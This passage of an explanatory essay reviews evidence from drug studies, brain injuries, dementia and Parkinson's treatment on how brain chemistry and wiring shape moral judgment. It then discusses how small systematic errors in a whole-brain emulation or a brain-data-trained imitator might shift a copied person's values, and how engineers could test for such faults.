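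The review *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reports that lowering people's serotonin made them reject more unfair offers. It also cites a combined analysis of 175 samples, with more than 6,500 people, in which lower serotonin function was associated with more aggression.

Citalopram could push the safety researcher either way. It might make her more reluctant to sign, because signing could hurt people outside the building, or more reluctant to refuse, because refusing would hurt the director standing in her office.

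A few hours is probably too short for a brain to rewire itself much. If someone could have mapped a volunteer's connectome before the drug and again at its peak, the two maps would presumably have been almost the same, though the volunteer might by then have wanted 73 pence instead of 44. The makers of a copy couldn't determine from the map alone which price it should want. They would have to get a serotonin level from somewhere else, and if they used a typical one, the copy might want a typical person's price.

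The wiring matters too. No dose of serotonin could give someone thirty years' knowledge of valves. The drug's effect also depends on the brain it acts on. Siegel and Crockett note that in the 2010 experiment, nearly all of citalopram's effect on moral judgments came from the more empathetic volunteers. An emulation with the right chemistry but the wrong wiring would presumably go wrong too.

Crockett and colleagues gave 86 other volunteers either a placebo or levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. On the placebo, people wanted more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves. On levodopa, this difference was not significant, and people gave the stranger about ten more shocks on average. The effect was weaker than citalopram's, and the statistical evidence for it was only moderate.

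### Cautious people who begin to gamble

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that make dopamine. Doctors treat it with levodopa and with *dopamine agonists*, drugs that imitate dopamine at its receptors. Some patients who take these drugs develop *impulse control disorders*, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sex. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* suggests that this was surprising at first, because people with Parkinson's are generally described as punctual, cautious and rigid.

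Early evidence came mostly from case reports and small samples. In 2010, Weintraub and colleagues published a much larger study, supported by a drug manufacturer. They interviewed 3,090 Parkinson's patients selected at random from clinic appointments, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders in patients with Parkinson disease*. But a single interview is poor evidence of whether a patient's gambling began before or after they started taking the drug.

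Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among patients with no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5 percent of those who ever took a dopamine agonist developed one within five years, compared with 12.4 percent of those who never did. The second figure is rough and could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 30 percent, because only 55 of the 411 had never taken a dopamine agonist. Higher doses and longer treatment were both associated with more disorders, but levodopa was not strongly linked to them.

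Doctors had chosen who got the drugs, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Parkinson's disease itself also damages the brain, but similar problems occur in people without Parkinson's who take dopamine agonists for a prolactinoma, a tumor of the pituitary gland. In one study that *Treatment of Prolactinoma* describes, 8 percent of the treated patients had signs of compulsive sexual behavior, compared with none of the controls. In these patients, though, neither the dose nor the length of treatment predicted who would have problems.

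A single dose of citalopram is a clearer case for the question about wiring than compulsive gambling that develops on a drug. The gambling may appear after months or years of treatment, and by then both the drug and the gambling could have changed the patient's synapses. A connectome mapped at that point might differ from one mapped before treatment, although nobody knows whether the difference would be recognizable.

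If the problem were purely chemical, it should fade when the patient stops taking the drug. Corvol and colleagues found that the disorders gradually resolved after people stopped. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, also found that most of these behaviors were less common in people who had stopped taking dopamine agonists than in those still taking them.

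*Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* reports less encouraging results. Of 78 patients with such disorders, followed for an average of 4.4 years, 54 percent still had one at the end. The paper suggests treating these disorders as chronic. But doctors decided to stop the drug in only 19 percent of these patients and to cut the dose by more than half in 13 percent, so many of the others were probably still taking enough to cause the problem.

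### Whom relatives still recognize

The drug experiments measured a few kinds of choice, whereas relatives of people with dementia can compare the whole person with the one they used to know. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses, who were close to someone with one of three diseases. Alzheimer's disease typically damages memory. The form of frontotemporal dementia that interested them damages the prefrontal cortex and often makes people dishonest, tactless or cold. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement.

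| Disease | "Still the same person underneath" | "Still know who the patient is" | Effect on daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The figures are average ratings from 1 to 5. The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, but relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel that they had lost the person.

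The relatives also rated how much each patient had changed in 15 moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, and in 15 other traits, such as humor and curiosity. Moral change was by far the best predictor of whether the patient seemed like a different person. With the other symptoms held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in moral change was associated with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change, compared with 0.15 for language problems. Memory loss and change in the other traits had no measurable effect.

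The lack of a measurable effect does not show that memory loss has no effect. Among the 114 Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28, about half the estimate for moral change, but the sample was too small to rule out zero. The relatives came from online support groups and rated everything in the same survey, so a wife who felt that her husband had become a stranger might also have rated him as less honest.

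*Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?* likewise found no correlation between memory problems and whether a relationship felt continuous. *The moral self and moral duties* cautions that when people answer such questions, it is hard to tell whether they mean "she is the same person" or "she is very similar". The laboratory doesn't need this distinction, because the researcher's colleagues want to know whether her copy resembles her in the ways that made them trust her.

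Dementia provides little evidence about whether wiring is enough to copy a person, because it destroys wiring and chemistry together. It suggests that a person can lose a great deal of memory before those who know her best stop seeing her as the same person. But an emulation that had forgotten half of the researcher's career might seem just like her and still be useless as a reviewer.

### Caring about the right things and judging well

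To refuse to sign, the researcher has to care whether people get hurt and work out that the file is dangerous. *Loss of values* would mean she no longer cared, while *loss of judgment* would mean she still cared but could no longer see the danger, weigh it properly or act on her conclusion.

Koenigs's patients come close to the first. They could reason and knew the rules, but felt little empathy or guilt. Frontotemporal dementia can have a similar effect. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review, attributes the unusual moral choices of patients with this dementia to a social and emotional deficit rather than a general failure of planning and self-control. It also reports that the deficit is especially strong in the easy dilemmas, which Koenigs's patients answered normally. So the disease seems to remove something that the more limited injuries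 spared.

Someone with Alzheimer's disease may lose the ability to plan or to follow a complicated argument and still be as kind as ever. In compulsive gambling and other impulse control disorders, the common symptom is instead a failure to resist an impulse that harms the patient or other people, according to *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Gatto and Aldinio, 2019). A man who gambles compulsively could love his family, know that he is ruining them and still drive to the casino.

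The line between values and judgment isn't always clear. A reviewer who ignored what people intended might treat a supplier's honest mistake like a cover-up. That could mean she no longer cared about honesty, or that she could no longer work out what the supplier was thinking.

The laboratory would need different tests for loss of judgment and loss of values. Files with hidden hazards would reveal poor judgment in a copy but much less about its values, since a copy that didn't care could find every hazard and still sign when the director asked. To detect that, the laboratory would need cases in which doing the right thing required a sacrifice, and it has records of only three times when the researcher refused.

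### How much usually survives

Most of these studies were designed to find changes, so they can make people seem more fragile than they are. *Changes in personality traits in patients with Alzheimer's Disease* notes that personality traits are generally consistent through adulthood and old age, and that progressive change may be a sign of disease. Traits stay consistent even though people sleep badly, fall ill, drink coffee and take medicines, all of which affect the brain's chemistry.

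Many people also keep their judgment through larger disturbances. The 12 people in Koenigs's study with damage elsewhere in the brain answered the dilemmas much as healthy people did. Nearly half of the patients who took dopamine agonists in Corvol's study were expected to go five years without an impulse control disorder. Of the 71 patients in *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* who had taken substantial doses for more than a year without trouble, 79 percent were still free of such disorders about four years later. Only 4.2 percent of the patients in the PRISM survey reported compulsive gambling.

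An emulation probably does not have to match every molecule of a brain to preserve someone's character. If the researcher's values survived thirty years of poor sleep and head colds, they might also survive small errors in a model of her brain. Her colleagues trusted her across that range of conditions, so an emulation would only have to stay within it.

However, the body can undo chemical changes in a living brain, and an emulation might lack the processes that do this. The body breaks down citalopram, and serotonin returns to its usual level. If modelers set the serotonin level wrong and left out the processes that regulate it, the error would persist, as if the person took the same pill every day for the rest of her life. This is one reason small but systematic errors in simulated chemistry could matter.

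### What a scan would have to record

If these results carry over to emulation, a scan of the researcher should record the type and number of receptors on each cell, as well as the wiring. It should also record *transporters*, proteins that remove a neuromodulator after its release, because citalopram works by blocking serotonin transporters. Siegel and Crockett describe a study in which people with more serotonin transporters in one part of the brainstem rejected fewer unfair offers. Two people could therefore behave differently partly because of a protein that a connectome leaves out.

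A scan of dead tissue can't show how much serotonin or dopamine was acting at a given moment, so researchers would have to measure that while the person was alive. They would have to do it on many days, because one afternoon's level would be a poor guide to the person's usual range. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale places transmitter concentrations at level 6. But one number could largely describe citalopram's effect on people's choices, so a few numbers for each brain region might be enough.

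Timing would also matter, because by the time technicians could map her brain, she might have been ill for months and taken strong drugs for pain. Even a perfectly accurate copy of her brain on its last day might differ from the person her colleagues had worked with. The engineers would have to decide which period of her life to reproduce, then adjust the chemistry to match it, which would require measurements taken years earlier.

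### The battery and the photographs

An injury shows that conduct depends on a brain region without showing what the region does. The injuries to Koenigs's patients therefore don't show that the damaged region stored their values. Taking the battery out of a phone likewise makes its photographs disappear, even though they are stored elsewhere in the phone.

Researchers still disagree about what the ventromedial prefrontal cortex does. Hu and Jiang (2014) write in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* that its precise function is underspecified. Regulating emotion, the role in their title, is one of several proposals. The review of lesion studies suggests instead that patients with damage to this region have trouble foreseeing the effects of their actions and responding to them emotionally.

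Damage to the hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory, can also change moral choices. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with such damage approved of harming one person to save several less often than healthy people did, the reverse of what Koenigs found. The patients' skin responses also indicated stronger emotional arousal. It is more plausible that both regions contribute to a process that involves much of the brain than that each holds a store of values. If each did, one store would apparently favor such sacrifices and the other would oppose them.

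The effects also depend on the age at injury. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and neighboring areas before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behavior, whereas Koenigs's patients, who were injured as adults, still knew the rules. The region may therefore help people acquire their values as well as act on them, and some of those values may be stored elsewhere. So the laboratory couldn't save money by scanning only that region of the researcher's brain in detail and modeling the rest on an average person.

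## A small systematic error in an emulation and how it might be detected

Suppose engineers scan the researcher's whole brain, including its chemistry, but the stain they use to count serotonin receptors gives a slightly high count in every cell. Each simulated neuron would then be slightly off in the same direction. In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky (2016) worried that a small error of this kind could turn an emulated person into a psychopath. He imagined asking a powerful AI to upload somebody, which would require a definition of accurate emulation that excluded such errors. He described what the definition had to achieve but did not supply one.

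### Why an exact copy is impossible

An emulation would be accurate enough if it always did exactly what the researcher would have done, but Yudkowsky rules this out because the brain is almost certainly chaotic, which means that tiny differences in its state grow rapidly. If errors doubled every tenth of a second, an error of one part in a million would reach full size after about 20 doublings, or two seconds. Measuring her brain a thousand times more accurately would delay this by only about ten doublings, or one second.

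Those numbers are invented, but Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) point out in *Whole Brain Emulation* that even three neurons can form a chaotic system. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* also reports that in awake mice, extra spikes in a single neuron rapidly set off responses across the surrounding cortex.

The researcher wouldn't match herself exactly either. If she lived the same morning twice, with one molecule out of place the second time, her neurons would soon fire at different times. She might phrase her report differently, but she would presumably still find the same hazard. Simulated networks can behave similarly. In *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the timing of the output spikes differed from trial to trial, even though the output neurons followed fixed rules. The network in *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* kept a stable representation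 of its sensory input while its spikes varied widely.

Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard: an emulation's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. Its behavior would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. The standard could still be strict where the brain has little noise. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, found that the responses of some touch neurons in mice often varied as little as is theoretically possible.

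Emulation also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and fades without following each atom, because the atoms' individual motions don't affect the larger pattern. They can't do this for turbulent water. If brains are like lasers at some level of description, modelers can safely ignore the random details below it. But a shift in the average of those details can still affect the larger pattern. For example, a program that tracks only the concentration of serotonin can leave out the position of each molecule, but the concentration must be right.

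### Which differences matter

Some differences are unavoidable, so somebody has to decide which ones are acceptable. Yudkowsky calls a simulation "adequate" if using it would produce almost as much expected value as using the original. By this standard, the laboratory's emulation would be adequate if it wrote "danger" where the researcher would have written "hazard", but not if it wrote "approved" where she would have written "refused", even though both are one-word differences.

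Physics alone doesn't make the second difference more important. Yudkowsky notes that one could equally well see a brain as a device that computes whether the number of synapse activations is odd or even. An emulation would get that wrong about half the time, and nobody would care.

He hoped engineers could avoid defining what people value by using a stricter standard, which he called faithfulness. It would rule out the harmful changes along with many harmless ones. Ideally, engineers could check it on neurons, synapses and small pieces of cortex instead of whole brains. He preferred this partly for ethical reasons, because an AI that tested its method by simulating millions of whole brains for ten seconds each might be creating millions of people and then killing them. But he also saw that checks on small pieces could miss an error that all the pieces shared.

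### A hundred trillion small errors

Suppose the emulation has 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, and the strength of each is wrong by a random 10 percent or so, some too strong and others too weak. The average of many independent errors shrinks with the square root of their number:

10% / √10<sup>14</sup> = 10% / 10<sup>7</sup> = one part in 10<sup>8</sup>

Suppose a better scan produces a second emulation but leaves every synapse 1 percent too strong. The average error is then 1 percent, a million times larger than before. An inspector who checked the synapses one at a time would still prefer the second emulation.

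The first result understates the harm from random errors, because nothing the researcher does depends on the average of all her synapses. A neuron with 10,000 synapses averages over only those, which leaves an error of about 0.1 percent. A memory that depends on a few synapses might get no protection from averaging.

Random errors can also add up to a systematic one. Suppose an effect depends on the square of a synapse's strength. A synapse that is 10 percent too strong then has an effect 21 percent too large, and one that is 10 percent too weak has an effect 19 percent too small. If the two are equally common, the average effect is 1 percent too large.

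A small bias can settle a close decision. Suppose the researcher refuses to sign whenever more than half of a certain 10,000 neurons fire. In a close case, each neuron has a 50 percent chance of firing, so she refuses about half the time. The number that fire typically varies by about 50 from one occasion to the next. If a bias lowers each neuron's chance to 49 percent, the expected number falls by 100, and she refuses only about 2 percent of the time.

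In a clearer case, each neuron might have a 55 percent chance of firing. The same bias would lower that to 54 percent, and she would still refuse practically every time, so tests on clear cases would not reveal the bias. Real neurons influence one another, so their variations would cancel less than in this example, and the bias would probably matter less. But a shift of one percentage point is much smaller than the noise in any single neuron, so engineers who applied the softer standard neuron by neuron would accept it.

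*Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations* (Hopkins, Mikaitis and colleagues, 2019) measured the difference between random and systematic errors in simulated neurons. The researchers used a computer built to simulate large networks of neurons, which stored most numbers in steps of 1/32,768 and had to round the result of each multiplication. They gave a model neuron a steady input and compared the time of its 650th spike with the time given by a much more precise calculation.

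When the program always rounded down, one type of neuron reached that spike 131 to 356 milliseconds too early, depending on how the program solved the equations. The run lasted about 69 seconds, so in the worst case the neuron was more than three spikes ahead. The team then had the program round up or down at random, with the nearer step more likely. The average error was then at most 4.4 milliseconds for both types of neuron they tested. Random rounding also did better than rounding to the nearest step in seven of eight comparisons, even though its individual errors can be twice as large.

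The team had run into this problem by accident in its earlier work, when its compiler rounded down by default and made the results less accurate. Nobody knows whether timing errors of this size would affect a person's behavior, but engineers could easily make a similar mistake in an emulation without noticing.

A part can also pass its check because the check supplies something the finished system lacks. Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro (2026) describe such a case in *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent*. An AI agent translated a climate model into another programming language, and the team compared each translated routine with the original, usually allowing an error of at most one part in ten trillion. The physics routines all passed, but a short run of the whole model gave systematically wrong figures for the infrared radiation reaching the ground.

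The tests had given the routines the correct surface temperature from the original model. The complete translation had to calculate that temperature itself, but the code for doing so was missing. Engineers might similarly test the researcher's simulated neurons by feeding them signals recorded from her brain. Every neuron could respond correctly even if the emulation never produced those signals on its own.

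### Faults that appear in minutes or months

An emulation might have the right forward dynamics but synapses that never change. According to the skeptical 2026 memo, such an emulation would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but not much longer. The fault would be easy to find with memory tests like those listed in Linssen and Koene (2025), *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. In one of these tests, a person sees a figure and has to pick it out after a delay. The emulation would fail if the delay were long enough.

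The emulation might keep much the same values it had on the day of the scan but lose most of its competence at long reviews. Even with those values intact, the laboratory couldn't rely on its refusals, because it might refuse to sign for a good reason, forget the reason ten minutes later, and give in when the director simply asked again.

Slightly wrong update rules would be harder to notice, because the emulation would hardly have used them on its first day. The memo compares the likely result to the effects of chronic drug exposure, which leave someone recognizably similar but with changed learning, emotions and personality. Suppose a wrong rule weakens the emulation's concern for strangers by 0.1 percent of its current strength each day. Nobody would notice the change from one day to the next, but after a year the emulation would have lost about 31 percent of that concern (0.999<sup>365</sup>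 ≈ 0.69). If each daily change were equally likely to strengthen or weaken the concern, the net change over the year would typically be about 2 percent.

An emulation's competence might survive a small systematic error better than its values would, because mistakes at work tend to get corrected. If the emulation misses a leaking valve, somebody may find the leak and tell it, but nobody is likely to tell it that it cares slightly less than it did last week.

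The memo notes that researchers can't easily measure the correct update rules, because imaging a synapse in full detail destroys the tissue, so they can't watch the same synapse change over several days at that resolution. It also argues that forward dynamics are fairly robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak, whereas drugs and lack of sleep readily disturb learning. However, Koenigs's patients could think and speak but made different moral choices, and a single dose of citalopram changed people's choices within hours. An error in the forward dynamics could therefore change an emulation's values from the start without making it incoherent.

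Errors in an emulation's chemistry could be obvious or hidden. If modelers left out the signals that control waking, the emulation might never wake up properly, and nobody would mistake it for the researcher. Slightly too much serotonin would affect the emulation from the start, but it might leave its competence unchanged and have a visible effect only when someone could get hurt.

Linssen and Koene also warn that a crude emulation might suffer from mental disorders that don't occur in nature and whose signs nobody would recognize.

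### A judge with nothing to compare

In a comment on Yudkowsky's proposal, Christiano suggested using a judge who tries to tell the copy from the original by their behavior. Ideally, the judge would be as capable as the copy's maker, who would try to fool the judge. This deals with the problem of chaos, because the judge can't identify the copy by a different choice of words if the original's own words would have varied.

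The test works only if the judge can learn to find the differences that matter. Christiano thought a powerful judge could probably do this easily if a difference was really important. He expected Yudkowsky to think this was much too hard to rely on.

A judge would have to choose the test situations well. Suppose the emulation acts differently from the researcher in one situation out of 1,000. A judge who tried 100 situations at random would have less than a 10 percent chance of finding a difference, and would need to try about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance. If the judge suspected that the error involved serotonin, they could start with situations in which somebody might get hurt.

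However, the judge also needs to know what the researcher would have done in those cases, and the scan has destroyed her brain. Climate scientists don't have this problem, because they can run their original again. Their models are chaotic too, so the same model soon produces different weather on a new computer. In *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015) measured the normal variation by running the accepted model for 151 one-year simulations, each starting with tiny random changes to the air temperature. A new version passes if its results are statistically indistinguishable from those runs. Previously, scientists ran the new version for several hundred simulated years and asked a senior colleague to approve it.

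The laboratory could run the emulation 151 times from the same morning, but its only record of the researcher is the answers she gave while she was alive. The engineers would also have to set some of those answers aside from the beginning, because they couldn't test the emulation with answers they had used to tune it.

An imitator might reproduce the remaining answers just as well. If both copies got them all right, the laboratory could still prefer the emulation because it trusted the scan and the model, but it would have learned nothing more about either from the test. And if the engineers kept adjusting the emulation until it passed, they would be training it to match her outputs, and the emulated brain might end up contributing as little to the copy's behavior as the worm's brain did to the digital sphinx's.

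### Other ways to check

Engineers could look for a small error by comparing the emulation's internal activity with recordings from the living brain. Linssen and Koene list possible measures, such as how often neurons fire, how long they pause between spikes and how closely their firing is synchronized. A mismatch can be hard to interpret because nobody yet has a general way to read the meaning of spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that tests should go beyond predicting activity and also cover responses to deliberate disturbances and behavior in a body.

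Engineers could use recordings to detect a shared bias if they averaged the errors instead of checking whether each one was small. But surgical teams can record only about 100 neurons at a time in a person. If each comparison has a random error of 10 percent, the average over 100 neurons is uncertain by 1 percent, as large as the bias in the example above. Detecting that bias reliably would take about 1,000 neurons.

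Engineers can detect some errors without any data from the original. For example, simulated neurons can start firing in unison if the program advances them in time steps that are too long. Linssen and Koene explain that this effect gradually disappears with shorter steps, so engineers can find it by reducing the step size and rerunning the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom propose building a "gold standard" model that is as detailed as possible, then simplifying it to see when its behavior changes. They also suggest testing the scanning software on virtual slices of an artificial brain whose wiring is already known. But if the programmers don't know that a certain neuropeptide matters, they will leave it out of both the detailed model and the artificial brain, so these tests won't reveal the omission.

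People who knew the researcher could also question her emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a personalized Turing test, which the emulation passes if those people can't tell its answers from hers. Colleagues might notice a moral change, as relatives of people with dementia did. But they would probably need to work with the emulation for months, since a short chat doesn't reliably expose even an imitator.

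Linssen and Koene expect that becoming an upload would change a person's needs, desires and goals, so they suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload, before such changes confuse the comparison. Early testing makes sense for a frozen emulation or a wrong serotonin level, but wrong update rules would have had almost no time to act. If the emulation seemed colder after six months, her colleagues couldn't be sure whether to blame a faulty rule or the experience of losing her body.

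Engineers would want to practice on animals first. They could teach a mouse to fear a sound, record its brain, scan it and see whether the emulation was afraid. The scan would kill the mouse, but they could repeat the procedure on its siblings. If the fear survived in 100 out of 100 mice, they could be fairly confident that the method failed less than 3 percent of the time. That would be good evidence that the method preserves simple memories in mice, but much weaker evidence that it preserves the researcher's refusals, because mice don't make judgments such as weighing a deadline against a stranger's safety. A stain could also be accurate in mouse tissue but give readings that are too high in the researcher's.

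### Whether fragility helps

*Human Minds are Fragile* argues that small physical changes to a brain can greatly alter a person's moral behavior. If so, describing a brain accurately enough may be as hard as describing human values directly. Commenters questioned some of the evidence. One pointed out that even well-known brain injuries affect individual patients in ways that are very hard to predict.

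Christiano replied that fragility could make the task easier. If a slightly wrong model of a person soon makes bad predictions, observers can quickly reject it. If a faulty emulation answers 5 percent of questions differently from the researcher, its chance of matching her on 100 questions in a row is only about 0.6 percent (0.95<sup>100</sup>). A model whose answers stayed the same despite large errors would be much harder to correct.

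Climate science offers some support for this. *Nine time steps*, by Milroy, Baker and colleagues, describes a quick test for the atmosphere that needs only the first nine steps of a simulation. But Baker and colleagues had started with the atmosphere partly because it changes fast, and they cautioned that a version whose atmosphere passed might still have faults in its oceans or ice. *CLM-JAX v3.2.46* (2026) tests a copy of a land model over five simulated years, partly to check processes that change slowly.

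An error in an emulation's values may take a long time to show. Christiano's reply works only if a fault affects behavior soon and somebody knows what the original person would have done. If an emulated researcher gradually lost concern for strangers, the loss might not change a single decision for months. The first decision it changed might involve a new kind of hazard, for which nobody knew what the original researcher would have decided.

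Accurate emulations will pass a test, but so will those with faults it can't detect. Suppose engineers make 100 emulations by different methods, of which 10 are accurate, 80 are visibly wrong and 10 have slowly changing values. If a test removes the 80, an emulation that passes has a 50 percent chance of being accurate, up from 10 percent. Repeating the same test won't raise that figure.

The laboratory could look for slow changes by saving a copy of the emulation on its first day. Every few months, engineers could start the saved copy from that state, give it and the working emulation the same difficult file, and compare their answers. With a loss of 0.1 percent a day, the two might begin to disagree on close cases within the year. But the researcher would also have changed during a year of reviews, and the comparison couldn't show whether she would have changed in the same way.

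## Imitators trained on brain recordings

The laboratory's engineers could record the researcher's brain while she works and train an imitator on both the recordings and her answers. They would learn something about how her brain works without mapping every synapse. Or, if they had already built an emulation, they could train a network that takes less compute to run and use it in the emulation's place.

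### A mouse filmed for life

At the workshop where Davidad presented his plan, another group wanted to copy a mouse without modeling its cells. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 4* describes this "lo-fi" (low-fidelity) project, whose participants included Jacob Cannell of the computing company Vast.ai and the independent researcher Gwern Branwen. According to Foresight Institute, Cannell told the workshop that a brain emulation could compete only if it cost no more than an AI with human-level abilities.

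The plan goes roughly like this:

1. Cameras and microphones record what the mouse sees, hears and does, ideally for its whole life.
2. Engineers build a simulated mouse in a simulated cage and train a neural network to control its body until it behaves as the real mouse did.
3. They scan the mouse's brain. With enough mice, they train a second network to predict the first network's settings from a scan.
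4. For a new mouse, they combine whatever scans and recordings they have.

Cannell argues that behavior carries information about the process that produced it, so a network trained on enough behavior should recover part of that process. He thinks the receptors Davidad wanted to map are much too fine a detail to matter for this. Knowledge of the brain would still help engineers choose the network's layout.

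A lifetime of film would rule out many wrong mechanisms that a few reports would not. But the network only has to match what the cameras recorded, and its units needn't correspond to neurons. Another difficulty with the third step is that many different settings can produce the same behavior, so a scan can't reveal which of them training produced, unless engineers find a way to make training always produce the same one.

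In *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, Mitelut proposes building models from both behavior and recordings from inside the brain. He describes a project at New York University that records rodents behaving naturally for weeks. He also proposes a kind of Turing test for how accurately a model reproduces an animal's natural behavior.

### Brain data that grows old

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* uses brain data so that the imitator doesn't have to average over conditions it can't see. The researcher flags the component 90 percent of the time when she is alert and 50 percent when she is tired. If a recording shows that she is alert, the correct probability for the imitator to predict rises from 70 to 90 percent.

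Given a recording made half a second before she ticked the box, the network could predict her choice from the signal that moves her hand and learn nothing about how she decided. The proposal is therefore to supply older and older recordings as training goes on. With a recording from ten minutes earlier, the network has to predict how a brain in that state would respond to the pages she has read since, and the hope is that it would do so by modeling her.

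However, old recordings bring the averaging back. Suppose that every ten minutes there is a 10 percent chance that she switches between alert and tired. If she was alert in a recording from an hour ago, the chance that she is alert now is

½ + ½ × 0.8<sup>6</sup> ≈ 63 percent

and the right prediction is about 75 percent, not much better than the 70 percent for a program with no recording. The engineers would need a delay long enough to stop the network from reading off her decision but short enough to keep its task easy. Nobody knows whether such a delay exists for decisions as slow as hers.

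According to the proposal, the biggest obstacle is that a person's actions also depend on what happens around her. If a supplier telephones with bad news, a program that has no record of the call has to infer it, so it starts to model not only the researcher but also the world. Training would therefore need a controlled environment in which everything that reaches her also reaches the program. That might be feasible for routine reviews in a quiet room, but much harder for an argument with the director.

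The proposal also warns against starting from a large language model. A network trained from scratch is less likely to begin much smarter than the person it copies, which would limit the damage if the other precautions failed. It would also lack the latent habits that a language model might have. But thirty years of one person's reports is very little text to learn English from.

### Distilling a finished emulation

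Simulating a brain takes a great deal of computing, as the Fudan project showed, so a laboratory with a working emulation would probably want a substitute that needs less. Engineers could give the emulation thousands of files and train a smaller network to reproduce its responses.

This network would have far more training data than an imitator of the living woman, whose record contains only three refusals. Engineers could put her emulation in front of a simulated director a thousand times, vary what he says, and train the network on all the results. They could also keep the emulation and consult it whenever the network, which would take less computing power to run, gave a surprising answer.

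Engineers could train imitators to match the emulation's neural activity as well as its answers, using a separate network for each brain region. A person speaks only two or three words a second, but an emulation of her brain would produce 8.6 billion spikes a second even if each of its 86 billion neurons fired only once every ten seconds. A network trained on answers alone would be more likely to lose her latent strengths and faults, as the students in the Korean experiment lost their teachers' latent abilities.

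But the examples would cover only situations that somebody thought to simulate. Slow changes would take especially large amounts of computation to copy, because to learn how a year of reviews would change her, the network would need examples from emulations that had lived through such a year. If emulations can suffer, producing those examples could also be cruel.

| Proposal | What engineers match | What they leave to training | Where the copy could go wrong |
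|---|---|---|---|
| Lo-fi uploading | Behavior recorded in great detail, sometimes with brain data | How the network produces the behavior | Situations nobody filmed |
| Imitator given brain data | Actions that follow a recorded brain state | How that state leads to the action | Unrecorded states of mind, and events the sensors missed |
| Distilled emulation | The emulation's answers or its neurons' activity | The smaller network's internal process | Situations nobody simulated, and slow changes |

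### Why more signals may not be enough

Davidad and Thiergart thought that the organizer's shortcut, a network trained to predict brain activity, might generalize wrongly. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Davidad still called it "a little bit better" than imitating words, because brain activity reveals more about the processes that produce a person's words. Thiergart expected that a model the size of GPT-4 or its successor would be large enough, and that the main limit would be a shortage of good recordings. She worried that the resulting model could be powerful without being aligned. They were still seeking funding to test whether brain data could make a language model better at predicting text and closer to human preferences.

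A simplified example shows how brain data could help without settling what the researcher would do. Suppose one signal in her brain measures how dangerous a file seems and another how much pressure she is under, each on a scale from 0 to 10. On quiet days the pressure is always 2, and she refuses to sign whenever the danger is above 5. At least two rules fit:

- Refuse if danger is greater than 5.
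- Refuse if danger minus pressure is greater than 3.

When the director walks in, the pressure rises to 6, and the danger is 8. She refuses under the first rule and signs under the second. An imitator trained on her reports might not represent pressure at all. Brain recordings would reveal both the danger and pressure signals, but even a thousand recordings from days when the pressure never changed wouldn't show which rule she follows. An accurate emulation would get the rule from how her neurons are connected.

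### Stripes, dots and a mouse on a treadmill

The recordings in the example lack the variation that matters, but a large experiment on mice shows that other recordings can contain it. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, showed natural videos to mice on a treadmill and recorded neurons in the brain areas that process vision. They trained a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons.

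Most of this network was a core that all the mice shared. Smaller parts accounted for each mouse's gaze direction, running speed and pupil size, and linked the core to each recorded neuron. To model four new mice, the team left the core unchanged and fitted only the smaller parts, using 4 to 76 minutes of natural video per mouse.

The team then tested the models on kinds of images not used in training, including flashing dots, drifting patches of stripes and clouds of randomly moving dots. It scored each model by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by the highest correlation possible given how noisy neurons are, so a perfect model would score 1.

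On new natural videos, the models with the shared core scored above 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of training video. On the drifting stripes, they scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes. Models trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour of video to reach either score. The square of a score is roughly the share of the predictable variation that a model captures, which is 42 percent at 0.65 and 30 percent at 0.55.

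So a network trained on brain activity can generalize usefully to images unlike those it learned from, though it still misses a lot. It can probably do this because natural videos are full of edges, spots and movement, so the test images combined familiar features in new ways. Recordings of routine reviews may contain nothing similar that would help a network predict a refusal under pressure. The mice were also only watching, and Wang and colleagues modeled only part of their visual system.

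Much of the improvement came from pooling data across mice. Pooling would help with a person too, because nobody could record the researcher for as long as engineers would like. Engineers could train a shared core on many people and fit a small part of the model to her, but that small part would then have to capture whatever makes her judgment unusual.

### Inside the mouse models

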